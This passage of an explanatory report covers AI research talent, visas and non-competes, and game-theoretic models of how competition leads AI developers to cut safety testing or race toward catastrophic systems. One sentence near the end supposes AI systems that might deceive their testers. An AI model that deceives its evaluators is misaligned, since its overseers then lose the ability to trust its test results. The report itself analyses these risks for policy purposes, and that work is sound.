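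In August the administration also proposed a separate fee of $103,265 that would apply to foreign graduates already in the country. It was still a proposal in mid-November, according to Pabian Law (2026). This fee would matter more for AI, because 55 per cent of people who earned PhDs in AI software fields at American universities in 2024 were not US residents. It would cover only visas under the annual cap. Universities are generally exempt from the cap, so start-ups would probably suffer most.

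Visa restrictions can also move jobs abroad. The economist Britta Glennon found that multinational companies that couldn't get H-1B visas under earlier limits hired more people in their foreign offices, especially in India, China and Canada. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is now expanding in India. Hiring abroad spreads work and experience to more countries, but the same few companies still employ the people.

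### Remedies and what they achieve

Governments can fund university posts for researchers who would otherwise go to industry. Canada has funded chairs for leading AI researchers since 2017. By Zeki's count, it gained many people around 2020 but was losing them by 2025. It might have lost more without the chairs, but nobody has a comparison that could show this either way. Most governments can't afford to match industry pay. An extra $1.5 million a year for each of 100 professors would cost $150 million a year, about 20 times the annual budget of NAIRR's operations centre. Chairs are more likely to keep people who value academic freedom and need only a decent salary and enough compute.

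Europe is attracting more interest from researchers in the United States. The number of US-based applicants for the European Research Council's early-career grants, which cover all sciences, rose from 60 in the 2024 round to 169 in the 2026 round, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Numbers That Signal a Talent Exodus*. Not all applicants win grants or move to Europe. Revelio Labs' *Europe's Bid for PhD Talent Is No Match for US Private Dollars* (2025) argues that public grants can't compete with private American pay.

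Joint appointments cost less. A professor who works part-time for a company gets a salary and access to chips from the company and can still teach. But Gofman and Jin's early draft left open whether part-time departures harm students less than full ones. A professor paid by a developer may also be slower to criticise it.

Training programmes in poorer countries add skilled people instead of relocating existing ones. The Deep Learning Indaba has brought African researchers together every year since 2017, apart from a break during the pandemic. Masakhane, the network behind the translation work in 16 African languages, grew out of that community. Most programmes report how many people attended or graduated, which doesn't show how many would have become researchers anyway. Graduates who find no job or compute at home have the same reasons to leave as anyone else.

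Return schemes try to bring emigrants back. Shi, Liu and Wang (2023) studied China's Young Thousand Talents programme, which offered scientists abroad money and positions in China. It attracted strong researchers but seldom the very best. Those who returned then published more papers as senior authors than similar scientists who stayed abroad, mainly because they had larger teams and more funding. The study covers science in general, but its findings probably apply to AI, where returning researchers need chips as well as a salary.

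Emigration can also benefit the home country. The economists Abarcar and Theoharides found that when the United States admitted more foreign nurses in the 2000s, so many Filipinos trained in the hope of leaving that about nine new nurses qualified for each one who left. Khanna and Morales describe a similar effect in India, where the chance of an American job drew students into computing and returning workers helped build the software industry. Emigrants also send money home and can supervise students or start projects in their home country.

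In AI research, these gains depend on whether universities at home can train more people. Nursing schools in the Philippines could expand quickly, but a country with a dozen AI researchers can't expand its AI training as easily, because the people who leave are also the people who would teach. Gofman and Jin's results suggest that later students are worse off when this happens. India is large enough to benefit from emigration, but a smaller country such as Rwanda may not be.

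### How people carry knowledge between rivals

Researchers who change employers take their experience with them, including knowledge of which experiments failed. Former OpenAI staff founded both Anthropic and Thinking Machines. Non-compete clauses, which forbid staff to join or start a rival for a time, slow such moves. California does not enforce them, which helps explain how Meta could hire so many people from nearby companies in one summer. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly held some departing staff to such clauses for up to a year.

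Michigan began to enforce non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used this change as a natural experiment, comparing Michigan's inventors with those in states that did not enforce the clauses. They found that mobility between employers fell by about 8 per cent in Michigan. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a court in Texas struck down the rule before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

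Without non-competes, a new developer can hire experienced people, and no company can keep a useful method to itself for long, including methods for making models safer. But the richest companies can also hire away a small rival's staff, as happened to Thinking Machines. A ban on non-competes therefore spreads knowledge more reliably than it spreads people. Employers can still sue to protect specific secrets, as xAI did in August 2025 when it accused a former engineer of taking confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI.

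### When AI systems do part of the research

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, including much of the programming. This could make skilled people less scarce. Whether it helps developers with few chips make progress depends on how well research labour can replace compute.

Economists often write research output as R = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where L is research labour by people or AI, C is compute for experiments, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a fixed supply of compute. If σ is below 1, output approaches a ceiling proportional to C as labour grows, because researchers run out of chips to test their ideas on.

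Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in 2025 using data on four AI developers. They got about 2.6 with one method and roughly zero with another that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. With so few companies and such different estimates, σ can't be determined from these data.

Another reason to expect compute to matter more is that AI systems that do research need chips to run. A developer that replaces an engineer with AI pays for computing instead of a salary. The researchers who told CSET in 2023 that talent limited them most might therefore give a different answer today. A small team like the one behind Apertus could use AI to find a software fault that once required a rare specialist, though it might have to rent that AI from a frontier developer. It would also still need millions of GPU-hours to train its model.

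People who can judge which experiments are worth running may become more valuable, since each of their decisions directs more compute. AI already wrote much of the code by May 2026, yet Epoch's estimates of pay for star staff from that month show no sign that AI developers had stopped competing for such people.

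## How competition can lead developers to cut safety

Developers bid so much for staff and chips because they expect a large reward for getting ahead. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when such a reward makes it rational for each developer to take less care than they would all like. It can't show how large the reward or the danger is, so the numbers in its models are only illustrative.

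### Two developers and one prize

Suppose developers A and B race for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning; otherwise the fast one wins. A careful winner causes no harm, but a fast winner has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, in which case neither gets the prize and both suffer a loss. The table shows their average payoffs for a loss of 100 each and for a loss of 500 each.

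| A's choice | B's choice | Payoffs to A and B, loss of 100 | Payoffs to A and B, loss of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Fast | Careful | 80, −10 | 40, −50 |
| Careful | Fast | −10, 80 | −50, 40 |
| Fast | Fast | 35, 35 | −5, −5 |

With the smaller loss, A does better by being fast whatever B does. It gets 80 instead of 50 if B is careful, and 35 instead of −10 if B is fast. B is in the same position, so both are fast and get 35, although each would get 50 if both were careful. Promises don't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each developer gains by breaking its promise even if the other keeps its own.

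With the larger loss, a developer that is fast against a careful rival gets only 40, so each developer prefers to be careful if the other is. But if the rival is fast, being fast is still better, because it yields −5 rather than −50. Economists call this an assurance game or stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. The game has two equilibria, one where both developers are careful and one where both are fast, and in each, neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

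Under these rules, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the probability of disaster exceeds 50/(100 + H), where H is each developer's loss. The threshold is 25 per cent for a loss of 100 and about 8 per cent for a loss of 500. Disagreement about the danger can therefore start a race. If the loss is 500 and A puts the risk at 2 per cent, A will be fast whatever B does. If B knows this, its best choice is to be fast too, even if it puts the risk at 20 per cent.

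Some developers' leaders have described their position as an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Such statements don't commit either company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what it would do. Amodei also said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

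### When the winner's precautions decide the outcome

Real developers can choose from more than two levels of care, and some are better at building AI than others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model that allows for both.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. The team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

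A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range up to a maximum, µ, which determines how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which rarely changes the winner if µ is 10 but nearly always does if µ is 0.1.

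If two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and µ and e are both 1, the stronger team always wins, but how safely it wins depends on what the teams know.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose the same level of safety, s. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. But the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the expected loss when s = µ/2e, which is 0.5 here, so the probability of disaster is 50 per cent.

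If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(1 + e), which is half its capability in this example. The stronger team chooses 0.4 and wins, and the probability of disaster is 60 per cent.

If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker team can threaten to drop every precaution, which would give it a score of 0.6. It would lose nothing by doing so, because it considers defeat as bad as disaster. To win, the stronger team then has to limit its safety level to the size of its lead in capability, which is 0.2, so the probability of disaster is 80 per cent.

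These are the results for one pair of teams. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues also give the average probability of disaster over all possible pairs:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, e = 1 | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Knowledge raises the danger because it gives some teams a reason to cut safety. A team that knows it is weak risks little by doing so, since it would probably lose anyway. A team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay in front. Teams that know nothing have neither reason. But in the last column, where enmity is moderate, the danger falls from 56 to 42 per cent when teams learn about each other, because a leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead.

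The table also shows that the danger falls when ability matters more or enmity is lower. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards methods in which cutting corners brings little advantage, and building trust through joint projects and shared discoveries. The number of teams also affects the danger.

The model is seriously limited because each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do. It also covers only knowledge about ability. Learning that a rival has slowed down, rather than that it is nearly as capable, could well make a developer more careful.

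### Releasing now or testing first

Companies often trade off speed and safety by choosing when to release a product. Choi and colleagues model this choice for two developers over two periods. Each developer has a new AI technology that is unsafe with probability λ. The developer can release it in the first period, or test it then and decide in the second whether to release it. A safe technology always passes the test, but the test catches an unsafe one only with probability β. Release reveals whether the technology is safe, because an unsafe one causes a disaster at once and the developer then withdraws it.

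A safe product earns its developer 1 per period if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs the developer L in liability. If the product is unsafe with probability λ, a developer that releases alone in the first period earns (1 − λ) − λL on average in that period. When λ is 0.55 and L is 1, this is a loss of 0.10. If tests are also perfect, the developers learn nothing from early release that they could not learn from testing, so both would wait if they wanted to maximise their combined profit.

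First-mover advantage can stop developers from waiting. A developer that releases first and proves safe keeps a share k of the market, more than half, when its rival arrives in the second period. This advantage matters only if both products are safe, because otherwise the two don't compete for the market. If the second period counts as much as the first, the gain from going first is the probability that both are safe, multiplied by k − ½.

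That probability depends on how similar the products are. If the risks are independent, both products are safe about 20 per cent of the time (0.45 × 0.45). But developers use similar methods, so their products may share the same flaws. If the correlation between the risks is 0.8, both are safe about 40 per cent of the time. In that case, with k at 0.8, a developer gains 0.12 (0.40 × 0.3) by going first, which is more than the loss of 0.10. So each developer releases an untested product whatever the other does, and both earn less than if they had waited.

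With independent risks, the gain is only 0.06, too little to justify releasing early alone. But if both developers release early, they split the market and the expected loss, so each one's expected loss falls to 0.05. Early release is therefore worthwhile only if the rival does it too. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. It is an assurance game because both developers waiting is also an equilibrium, and it leaves both better off.

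In practice, tests miss some dangers, so an early release can also help reveal them. If rival products share the same flaws, the other developer learns from the release too, at no risk to itself. This creates the opposite problem to rushing, in which each developer waits for the other to release first.

Which problem arises depends largely on λ, the probability that a product is unsafe. Choi and colleagues analyse the case where liability equals one period's profit and the two periods count equally. When λ is below 0.5, early release pays for itself, so the developers would release at once even if they cooperated. Above 0.5 there are three regimes. If the first mover keeps 80 per cent of the market, the boundaries between them are at about 0.62 and 0.73, according to their formulas.

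Between 0.5 and 0.62, some combinations of test quality and correlation lead to a race to the bottom, in which both developers release early although their combined profit would be higher if both waited. Between 0.62 and 0.73, they can wait too long. Their combined profit would be highest if both released and learned from the result, but one or both hold back to watch the other. Above 0.73, the danger is so great that neither releases in the first period, whether they compete or cooperate.

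However, "too long" here means longer than is best for the developers' profits. Choi and colleagues find that if a disaster would harm society far more than it would harm the developers, and the two periods count about equally, society is best off when neither developer releases early. In that case, waiting for a rival to go first would benefit society.

Better tests also have a mixed effect. When tests are poor, early release may be the only way to learn much, so developers would choose it even if they decided together. When tests are good, developers have more to gain from waiting, so more is lost if competition leads them to release early.

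### How much liability is enough?

A developer bears only part of the harm from a disaster and receives only part of the benefit from a safe product. Choi and colleagues show that its interests match society's when these two shares are equal. If a safe product brings the developer a profit of 1 and its customers a benefit of C, and a disaster does total harm D, the liability that achieves this is L = D/(1 + C).

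For example, suppose a product gains its developer 1 and its customers 3, and a disaster would do harm of 20. The developer collects a quarter of the total benefit, so it should pay a quarter of the harm, which is 5. If it had to pay all 20, it would hold back some products that are worth the risk to society.

This rule is correct for a developer without competitors. With two developers, it aligns their combined profit with society's interest, but each may still release early to take customers from the other. Preventing that would require a weaker first-mover advantage, less similar products or direct regulation of releases.

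Choi and colleagues suggest that public compute programmes such as NAIRR could make products less similar by letting academics try different approaches, and that support for open-weight models could weaken first-mover advantage. The first idea is plausible, though NAIRR's capacity is tiny compared with a frontier developer's. The second could backfire, because if many companies build on the same open-weight model, their products will share its flaws.

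The model also leaves out how much developers spend on making a product safe, and it assumes they can withdraw a dangerous product before it does further harm. It therefore applies better to a faulty medical assistant than to a system that nobody can switch off.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Developers can respond to each other over months or years, which may make restraint easier, but only if they can tell what their rivals are doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two developers that keep improving their technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced developer's technology, and a disaster ends profits for both.

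If each developer can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where the extra profit from pulling ahead of an equal rival no longer justifies the risk. A developer that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue alone.

If a developer stops racing and its rival is slow to find out, the rival keeps racing. The developer that stopped then loses ground and is still exposed to the danger the rival creates. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. In one example, this requires an average delay of more than 15 units of time. If the unit is a year, even a poor monitoring system should be able to detect a stop sooner than that.

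But that example assumes that each developer knows the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh also consider developers that suspect their rival will never stop, whatever the danger. If they have very little trust in each other, both race until disaster. With somewhat more trust, faster news can make things worse, because a developer loses less by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. Suppose each developer in the example sees only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. Both can agree to stop together if news takes three units of time to arrive, but not if it takes one. If it takes half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a rational rival will follow quickly. Such low trust is enough here because the assumed danger is extremely high.

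In a second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), developers can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the developers' top speed, and there is danger only when the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. Developers can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety research.

A developer's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Safety research moves at a fraction g of the developers' top speed. Lasting restraint is impossible if the danger, measured as a rate of disaster over time, is below (1 − g)(α − β). Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at full speed regardless of the situation is not. Between the two limits, both are equilibria. For example, if g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research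 lowers both limits, so restraint becomes possible at lower levels of danger.

These results assume that rivals can see each other's progress. In practice, a developer may use a new model internally for some time before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between making a model and releasing it. During the lag, a developer can race in secret and build a lead before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't catch up.

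The lag before rivals learn of a developer's progress matters most at intermediate levels of danger, where pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. At low levels, pacing fails however short the lag is. At high levels, it can last with any lag because racing is too dangerous even with a head start. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a developer's internal models, such as the research group METR, could help by shortening the lag.

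This is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge raises the danger, because the two results concern different kinds of knowledge. In the earlier model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but can't make their own caution depend on what their rivals do. In the later ones, developers learn what their rivals have done and can respond to restraint by showing restraint themselves. Publishing test scores that show two developers to be about equally capable might therefore speed up a race, while proof that one of them has paused might slow it down.

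### Does safety always cost speed?

The prisoner's dilemma in the two-developer game depends on a fast developer always beating a careful one. Suppose instead that the fast developer wins only 55 per cent of the time, and that a disaster costs each developer 100. Being fast against a careful rival now brings 44 instead of 80, which is less than the 50 from being careful. Being careful against a fast rival brings 39.5, which is more than the 35 from being fast. Caution is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. In this example, that is no longer true once the fast developer wins more than about 59 per cent of the time.

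Much safety work probably does little to slow a developer down. Training that stops a chatbot from inventing facts or insulting people also makes it a better product, so a developer would do it even if it cared only about winning. The race models apply to other safety work, such as spending two months testing for a rare kind of misuse that ordinary customers will never notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautiously warns that companies that invest heavily in reducing risks "may face competitive disadvantages".

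This also makes the theory hard for outsiders to test, because a developer could spend more on safety every year while cutting the safety work that doesn't help it compete.

### Does the loser suffer too?

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) argues that the risk of a shared disaster gives countries no reason to slow down in a race such as one between the United States and China. If a country expects to suffer as much from a rival's disaster as from its own, waiting does not protect it. The harm from a disaster therefore does not affect its decision, which depends only on the benefit of winning.

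The payoff table shows when this reasoning holds. If B is fast, A faces the same 10 per cent risk whatever it does, so however large the loss is, A gains by being fast because it gets a chance at the prize. But if B is careful, A would create the risk by being fast, and a large enough loss deters it. Tan's argument therefore assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway. Fudenberg and Koh also model a shared disaster, but their result is more hopeful because their developers can slow down in response to each other.

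Tan also argues that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. But an accident could convince developers that the risk is higher than they thought. If the loss from a disaster is 500 and an accident raises both developers' estimate of the risk from 2 to 10 per cent, they move from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. Both could then choose caution, provided they trusted each other to do the same.

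A loss that falls only on the developer responsible is a stronger deterrent than a shared one. In the two-developer game, if the winner alone bears the loss from its disaster, a loss of more than 900, or nine times the prize, makes caution the better choice even against a fast rival. No shared loss can do this. Tan likewise finds that making the responsible party bear enough of the loss restores the value of waiting. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and after the worst disasters there might be no court to make it pay.

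At the other extreme, the harm may fall entirely on outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of people who appear in AI-generated sexual images without their consent. If they aren't the developer's customers, they can't punish it by switching to a competitor. This is the simplest form of hazard externality, and developers could ignore it even without a race.

### The case that rivals compete on safety

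Companies in many markets advertise safety, and a dangerous product can ruin its maker. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expects AI developers to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" (after the American nuclear accident of 1979) because the public and regulators would turn against them. But if the public blames the whole industry, careful developers also suffer for a careless rival's accident, so the loss is again partly shared.

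In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses a formal model to argue that competition can increase spending on safety. A provider sells access to an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training.

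Having fewer accidents lowers an agency's costs, which helps it take customers from the others. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. Tsoy's formulas imply that when two agencies offer services halfway between unrelated and identical, a cut in accident costs is worth a third more to each agency than to the industry as a whole. But adding agencies also lowers each one's profit, which can reduce its spending on safety.

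The provider, by contrast, may spend too little on safety training, because the training helps every agency but the agencies keep part of the gain when they bargain over fees. This weakens the argument in the most important case, since the provider is the one that resembles a frontier developer. The main model has only one provider, so it covers competition among an AI developer's customers, not among developers. Tsoy also limits the analysis to minor errors and excludes catastrophes.

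Research on other products is also mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews economic studies of product safety and finds that companies tend to take less care when customers can't see how safe a product is. Competition can also reduce the return on safety research paid for in advance, because each company has fewer sales to spread the cost across. In theoretical models, greater liability generally leads companies to take more care, but in practice it sometimes has little or no effect on product safety.

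Both conditions apply to much of frontier AI. A bank can test whether a model makes mistakes with its customers' accounts, and switch to another developer if it does. But it can't easily test whether the same model would help someone make a biological weapon, and it has little commercial reason to try. Developers also do most of their safety research before they know how well a model will sell.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that customers' demands or the fear of costly regulation may make safety profitable, but warns that a race can distort how developers weigh its costs and benefits. The race may affect some kinds of safety work more than others. For example, a developer that wants a bank as a customer has good reason to spend another month making its model reliable, but competition may tempt it to make up that month by shortening its tests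 of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons.

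## What more developers would do to the race

Public compute, shared data and open-weight models could all bring more developers into the race, but whether they do depends on who receives them. Suppose a government can decide who uses 100,000 advanced chips, about as many as one of the EU's planned gigafactories would have. If it takes them from one large developer and divides them among four small ones, there are more competitors but no more chips. If it buys new chips and founds a company to train frontier models, it adds both a competitor and computing power. If it lends a hundred chips to each of a thousand university groups, there are more researchers but probably no new competitor at the frontier. These choices have quite different consequences for safety, but people argue about "wider access to compute" without saying which one they mean.

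### Dividing a fixed stock

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. In the model, when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of the pool into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

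A simpler race than theirs shows why this can happen. Suppose each developer's chance of winning equals its share of all the chips used for speed, and the winner causes a disaster with a probability equal to the fraction of its own chips that it used for speed. A developer gets 1 if it wins safely and nothing otherwise. With N developers of equal size, each does best to use (N − 1)/(2N − 1) of its chips for speed. This fraction, which is also the probability of disaster, is 33 per cent with two developers, 43 per cent with four and 47 per cent with ten.

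A developer gains more from favouring speed over safety when it has more rivals, because a small developer takes nearly all of its gains from others. With one rival, a developer that puts 10 per cent more chips into speed improves its chance of winning by about 5 per cent. With nine rivals, it improves its chance by about 9 per cent, and safety falls by the same amount in both cases.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of companies above which each company expects AGI to leave it worse off, yet they all race anyway. With fewer companies, each can expect to gain from AGI even after allowing for the risk. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that companies race because staying out doesn't protect them from a rival's disaster, which is much the same reason Tan gives for countries. This might explain why some company leaders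 warn about the technology and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it.

In this model, giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are fewer companies than the critical number, and more dangerous if there are more. A likely reason is that companies differ in whether they benefit from delay. Those that expect to gain from AGI want it soon, and because extra resources shorten the wait, they can devote a larger share of their resources to safety. Those that expect to lose from AGI benefit from delay, but holding back delays it less when their rivals have more resources.

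A government could therefore make AI safer by giving more compute to each of three developers, but less safe by giving the same amount to each of ten. The critical number depends on assumed payoffs that nobody can measure, so a government can't use the model to work out whether today's industry is above or below it. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That may be good advice for avoiding a catastrophe, but most people who call for wider access want more competitors.

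A government could also enter the race with a public developer that puts safety before speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can help in some conditions, partly because private companies respond by becoming more cautious themselves. But the public developer has to actually be cautious, and its rivals have to believe that it is. Otherwise it is just another competitor, and a government that feared falling behind another country might well order it to hurry. UChicago Harris reports that Switzerland is advancing a similar approach, but the Swiss model, Apertus, is too far behind the frontier to have much influence on the leading companies.

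### Adding developers that have their own chips

The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers newcomers that bring their own compute, so the industry's total grows with each one. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its compute to use for capability research. More capability research means an earlier finish but leaves less time for safety research to reduce the danger.

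Gan adds up the danger over the whole period into one number, the cumulative hazard. Cutting it by 0.01, or 1 per cent, lowers the probability of catastrophe by at most one percentage point. A developer accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts the hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers. The discount rate, r, is the share of their value that profits lose by arriving a month later, and Gan sets it at 0.25 per cent. κ measures how much a head start helps. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival to the commercial prize by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies those odds by about 2.5. Here π is the prize's share of everything the developers will own at the end. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times what each developer keeps whether or not it wins, so π = 3/(3 + N).

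The formula compares what a developer gains and loses by finishing a month earlier. The developer gains r from not waiting and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds. It counts only one Nth of the danger that its speed adds to the industry, so the month has to be N times as valuable for safety before the developer will wait. Under a common rule, everyone slows down together, so nobody's odds change. The industry also counts all of the danger, so the threshold is r.

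| Developers | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Threshold (% a month) | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | – | – | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

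The last three columns are outputs of a scenario, not estimates of what will happen. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three developers would use half their compute for research. The model can't be used to check those numbers, only to calculate how the outcome changes when an input changes. For example, if full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the threshold for three developers falls from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent a month, which is still about seven times the threshold under a common rule.

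In the row for four developers, they use 95 per cent of their compute for capability research and 5 per cent for safety, which leaves none for serving customers. A real developer needs customers' money to pay for its chips. Gan leaves this income out of the developers' goals, and so probably exaggerates how hard they would race.

The table covers the case in which the industry's total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. Gan also considers the case in which each developer's systems add their own danger. In that version of the formula, the threshold is 7.5 per cent for two developers, 8.3 for three and 8.0 for four, so a fourth developer would make each of the others slightly more careful. But it would also add more systems that could go wrong, and the total risk still rises with every addition from one developer to five.

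### A model in which two rivals are the worst case

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that developers are most reckless when there are two of them, and that further rivals make them less reckless. This seems to contradict Polborn's joint paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In the 2025 paper, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The danger depends only on the choice of the least careful developer.

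With N developers, the pressure to loosen restrictions is α(N − 1)v/[N(N + v)], where v is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how far a stronger technology decides the winner. If v is 0.5 and α is 1, the pressure is 0.100 with two developers, 0.083 with four and 0.043 with ten. With many rivals, each has only a small chance of winning, and slightly stronger technology seldom changes who wins. The danger does not shrink in the same way, because a developer that loosens its restrictions further than the others creates all of the additional risk by itself.

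This depends on v. By the same formula, three developers are under more pressure than two if they value winning more than avoiding the catastrophe. It would be strange to value winning more than avoiding human extinction, but perhaps not more than avoiding mass unemployment, which Polborn mentions as another possible reading of the catastrophe.

The result is also less reassuring than it sounds because all developers end up with the same restrictions, and the one that most wants to win determines how loose these can get. A newcomer that resembles the existing developers would reduce the pressure, but one that cares more about winning than they do could make everyone less careful. The more developers a government supports, the more likely it is that one of them is like this. Polborn also assumes that the dangerous level is the same for every developer. If each developer's systems can fail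 in their own way, Gan's second version seems closer to the truth, and in that version the total risk rises even though each developer may be more careful.

### Cheaper compute and whom to subsidise

Governments can also change the price of compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Safety means the odds of avoiding a disaster, and it may become harder to achieve as performance improves. α and β measure how quickly safety and performance, respectively, grow with the compute devoted to each, and θ measures how much safety falls as performance improves. If the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes the world less safe exactly when θ is greater than α/β.

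Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that four times the compute doubles performance and would also double safety if performance stayed the same. If θ is 1.5, a developer that quadruples its spending on both performance and safety ends up with odds of avoiding disaster that are 29 per cent lower. If θ is 0.5, they are 41 per cent higher. A general subsidy for compute may help or harm, depending on how much harder it is to make more capable models safe. Jensen and colleagues cite one early experiment in which a language model's helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as its size increased. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about systems that might deceive their testers.

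If a government gives one developer a large enough subsidy, rivals can no longer compete, and the favoured developer can be as careful as it likes. In the model, a government that spends enough can bring the probability of disaster as close to zero as it wants. A small subsidy may instead raise that probability by intensifying the race without ending it. The result for large subsidies assumes that a developer wants performance only in order to win. One that wanted better AI for its own sake would keep hurrying after its rivals had given up.

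Few governments could afford such a subsidy, and most have smaller ones in mind. Jensen and colleagues therefore examine offering half-price compute to one of two developers, where one developer gets twice as much performance as the other from the same amount. If safety suffers noticeably as performance improves, helping the stronger developer is better than helping the weaker one, because a wider gap reduces the pressure on the leader. If safety suffers greatly, no subsidy is best. A government that supports a national champion usually helps a developer that is behind, which by this reasoning is the more dangerous choice.

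Giving the chips to the more careful developer can make the race safer or more dangerous. In the model, it makes the race safer if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. When the two developers differ less, it can increase the risk, because the less careful one responds to a stronger competitor by cutting more corners. Sometimes it is safer to subsidise the less careful developer, which then feels less need to hurry. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many chosen values, so they are not general proofs, and neither developer in the model can drop out. But they are a good reason to distrust simple rules about whom to support.

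Fudenberg and Koh find that two equally capable developers both pause when AI is only slightly ahead of safety research, and race only when it is further ahead. A narrow gap between developers is therefore not always dangerous, and helping rivals catch up might do less harm early on than later.

### When one developer slows down

In Gan's scenario with three developers, if one cuts its research to the 0.06 per cent that a common rule would require, the others slow down too, but only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about 27 per cent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

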